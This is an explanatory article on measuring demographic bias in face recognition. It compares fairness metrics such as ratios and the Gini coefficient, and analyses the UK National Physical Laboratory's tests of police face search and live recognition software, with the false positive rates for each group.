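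The average error rate depends heavily on who is in the test. In IJB-A, an older set of test photographs, 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4 percent were lighter-skinned men. With that mix and the same error rate for each group, Microsoft's average error rate would have been 2.2 percent instead of 6.3 percent, and its worst-group error rate would still have been 20.8 percent.

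The companies released new versions, which Raji and Buolamwini tested on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, depending on the company. *Gender Shades* also prompted NIST to start assessing demographic differences, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In 2019, NIST reported demographic differences in most face recognition algorithms.

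### Ratios, geometric means and the Gini coefficient

Face recognition software compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the software wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs of the same person that it wrongly rejects. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports false match rates for 50 groups, combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each algorithm's threshold gives an overall rate of 30 false matches per million comparisons.

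NIST lists several ways to summarise the 50 rates. The invented example below applies them to three algorithms that differ only in group A.

| | Algorithm U | Algorithm V | Algorithm W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, false matches per million | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group B | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Group C | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Group D | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Highest / lowest | 8 | 800 | undefined |
| Highest / arithmetic mean | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
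| Highest / geometric mean | 2.8 | 8.9 | undefined |
| Average distance from geometric mean, in powers of ten | 0.30 | 0.98 | undefined |
| Gini coefficient | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average difference between two groups divided by twice the mean:

G = Σ abs(Yᵢ − Yⱼ) / ( K(K − 1)Ȳ ),

where the sum covers each pair of groups once. It runs from 0, when all groups have the same rate, to 1, when one group has all the errors. This version includes a correction for small numbers of groups, which *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) also uses. Without it, the highest possible value for four groups would be 0.75.

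Algorithm V is at least as good as U for every group, but its ratio of highest to lowest rate is 100 times as large. Dividing by the geometric mean instead of the lowest rate reduces this effect. In this example, cutting group A's rate to a hundredth of its value multiplies the measure by 3.2. With NIST's 50 groups, the same cut in one group's rate would raise the measure by only about 10 percent. A single rate of zero still makes the measure undefined, however many groups there are.

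Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes NIST's 2022 draft report, Interagency Report 8429. The draft's leading candidate for measuring bias was the highest group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. Almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but scores for false matches ranged from about 6 to over 300. Corsight announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for Black and white people, but the algorithm scored 20.63. An algorithm can have equal rates for two groups and still have a rate 20 times the typical one for another group.

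The draft also discusses how to avoid penalising an algorithm that has a near-zero rate for one group and a low rate for another, when a rival is less accurate for both. The *Gender Shades* results contain such a case. Microsoft's program had a lower error rate than IBM's in all four groups, but its Gini coefficient is 0.78 against IBM's 0.67. IBM's ratio of highest to lowest error rate is 116, and Microsoft's is undefined because its lowest rate is zero. Choosing by either measure would therefore favour IBM's less accurate program. The worst-group value and the max-min gap both favour Microsoft's.

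Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) argue for the Gini coefficient in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. They wanted a measure with a fixed range that still works when a group's error rate is zero. They warn that someone could choose the groups to get a good score, and recommend publishing the grouping and the group sizes. If groups A and D in the example are equally large, merging them under algorithm U gives a combined rate of 45 and lowers the coefficient from 0.51 to 0.24.

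Vemury and Howard point out in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (2022) that an algorithm could be perfectly fair by declaring every pair of faces a match, so they suggest discarding any algorithm that another beats on both fairness and accuracy. This reduced 127 algorithms to nine.

For more than two groups, the international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024), includes both the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean and the Gini coefficient. Scores that combine false matches and false non-matches appear only in an informative annex. A revision of the standard began in January 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*.

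The standard also recommends using the same threshold for every group, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026). Some researchers instead set each group's threshold to maximise accuracy for that group, which makes an algorithm look fairer than it would be in use. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that NIST's latest results still showed gaps between demographic groups.

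### The UK police face search

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 searches a month, typically with stills from security cameras, phones or doorbells. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software, which is made by Cognitec, and the government published the laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, in December 2025.

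The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups. A false positive occurs when a search for someone who is not in the database returns at least one candidate above the match threshold. NPL analysed these errors at a threshold of 0.8.

| Group | People | False positive rate | Standard error |
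|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 401 | 2.7% | 0.5 |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 1.1 |
| Black | 111 | 5.5% | 1.5 |
| White | 168 | 0.04% | 0.04 |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.9 |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 2.2 |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 2.6 |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

On average, about one such search in 37 (2.7 percent) goes wrong, but this figure hides differences between groups. The unweighted average of the three ethnic groups, 3.2 percent, hides them too. Separate results by ethnicity show a large disparity, but the 5.5 percent rate for Black people is misleading for Black men, whose rate is 0.4 percent. Results by both ethnicity and sex show that the errors among Black people almost all involve women, whose rate is 9.9 percent. Black women were 15 percent of the volunteers but accounted for more than half of the false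 positives.

NPL correctly averaged each person's searches before calculating standard errors. The 95 percent interval for Black women runs from about 5 to 15 percent. The difference between Black women and Black men (p < 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for the handful of comparisons in the report, but the difference between all women and all men (p = 0.025) might not.

It is less certain that Black women are the true worst group. A simple pairwise comparison with a Bonferroni correction rules out four of the other five groups, though it rules out Asian women only narrowly. Asian men could also be the worst group.

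The lowest rate, for white people, is even less certain. It equals its standard error, which happens when one person accounts for all of a group's false positives. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is about 138, but it would have been half that if one more white volunteer had had the same result, and undefined if no white volunteer had had a false positive.

### How the threshold changes the verdict

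The next table uses NPL's results at four thresholds. The last two columns compare the six combined groups.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | Highest / lowest | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | undefined | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | undefined | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 24 | 0.57 |
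| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.5 | 0.41 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 more than halves the Gini coefficient but produces far more false positives in every group, which is a real example of levelling down. The average and the worst-group value both get worse, as they should. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would cut the false positive rate for Black women by seven-eighths and lower the true match rate by 1.6 percentage points.

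As with COMPAS, the worst group depends on the kind of error. At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives, but it found 83 percent of true matches for Black men, the lowest share for any group, compared with 99 percent for Asian men.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) does not give the threshold that police use. It says the software finds over 99 percent of true matches at the police setting, which is consistent with a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. It reports no false positive rate for any group and says only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include members of some groups.

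### From the test to police work

A false positive mainly affects people already in the database, because one of them may become a suspect. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the searched photograph, so it matters how often each group is searched for. Black women make up only 1 percent of arrests in NPL's report, so weighting the group rates at threshold 0.8 by arrests lowers their average from 2.7 percent to about 0.6 percent without changing the risk to any group.

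NPL concludes that the mix of people in the searches can have a larger effect than algorithmic bias. But when it weighted searches by arrests at a threshold of 0.7, Black women were 1 percent of the people searched for and 9 percent of the top candidates. Part of that excess comes from the test database, which had as many images of Black women as of white men.

If the 19 million photographs in the real database have the same mix as the arrests, it contains about 190,000 images of Black women, roughly 6 times as many as the test database, and 13 million of white men, roughly 440 times as many. More images mean more chances of a false match, so at the same threshold every group's rate would probably be higher than in the test, and white men's would rise most. The gap between groups could therefore be smaller in police work than in the test. The test also used photographs of volunteers that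 were generally good, unlike many stills from security cameras.

### What the Home Office and police did

The Home Office bought a new algorithm and planned to try it in police work in early 2026. Police reissued their training and guidance, which require a trained user and an investigating officer to check every potential match by eye. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine the issue. NPL did not test how well officers catch the software's mistakes, so its results don't show whether these checks protect the public.

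The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, and called this disappointing. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully pressed to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. According to Biometric Update, Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has since updated it several times.

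NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested Idemia's replacement for the Cognitec software on the same volunteers. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 (the scale differs from Cognitec's), the Idemia software found every true match and returned no false positives. To avoid false positives, the Cognitec software needed a threshold of 0.9, at which it missed 8 percent of true matches. The replacement is therefore better both on average and for the worst-off group.

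The perfect score is limited evidence because NPL identified the ideal range from the same searches that produced it. A database 100 times as large would also offer many more chances of error. Even with no false positives among 60 Black women, the software could sometimes wrongly match as many as 5 percent of Black women.

At a lower threshold, where the overall false positive rate was 5 percent, the rate was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.6 percent for Black men. NPL did not count this difference as significant because a test across all six groups gave p = 0.068. For the old software, NPL had compared women and men within each ethnic group. The same comparison for the new results gives a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction, so the choice of test affected the conclusion.

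### The 2026 test of live recognition

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. For NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. Police guidance suggests false alerts should affect fewer than one in 1,000 passers-by. If differences between groups are statistically significant, NPL applies this limit to the group with the highest false alert rate, which is a sufficientarian rule for the worst-off group.

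At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, NPL expects one false alert per 1,900 people on average, well within the limit. For Black women it expects one per 375, so the system fails. With a watchlist of 1,800, the expected rates are one-tenth as high and the system passes.

At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, NPL considers the system equitable because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts, and five of them were for one Black woman, whom the system wrongly matched on about half of her walks. The expected false alert rate for Black women with a watchlist of 18,000 is 0.083 percent, below the limit of 0.1 percent, but two false alerts for one other Black woman would have raised it above that limit.

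In NPL's tables, Black women had the highest false alert rate at every threshold from 40 to 60. The lack of statistical significance at 55 is therefore weak evidence that the disparity disappears there. The certification check described earlier, with a tolerance of one in 1,000, would be a safer rule.
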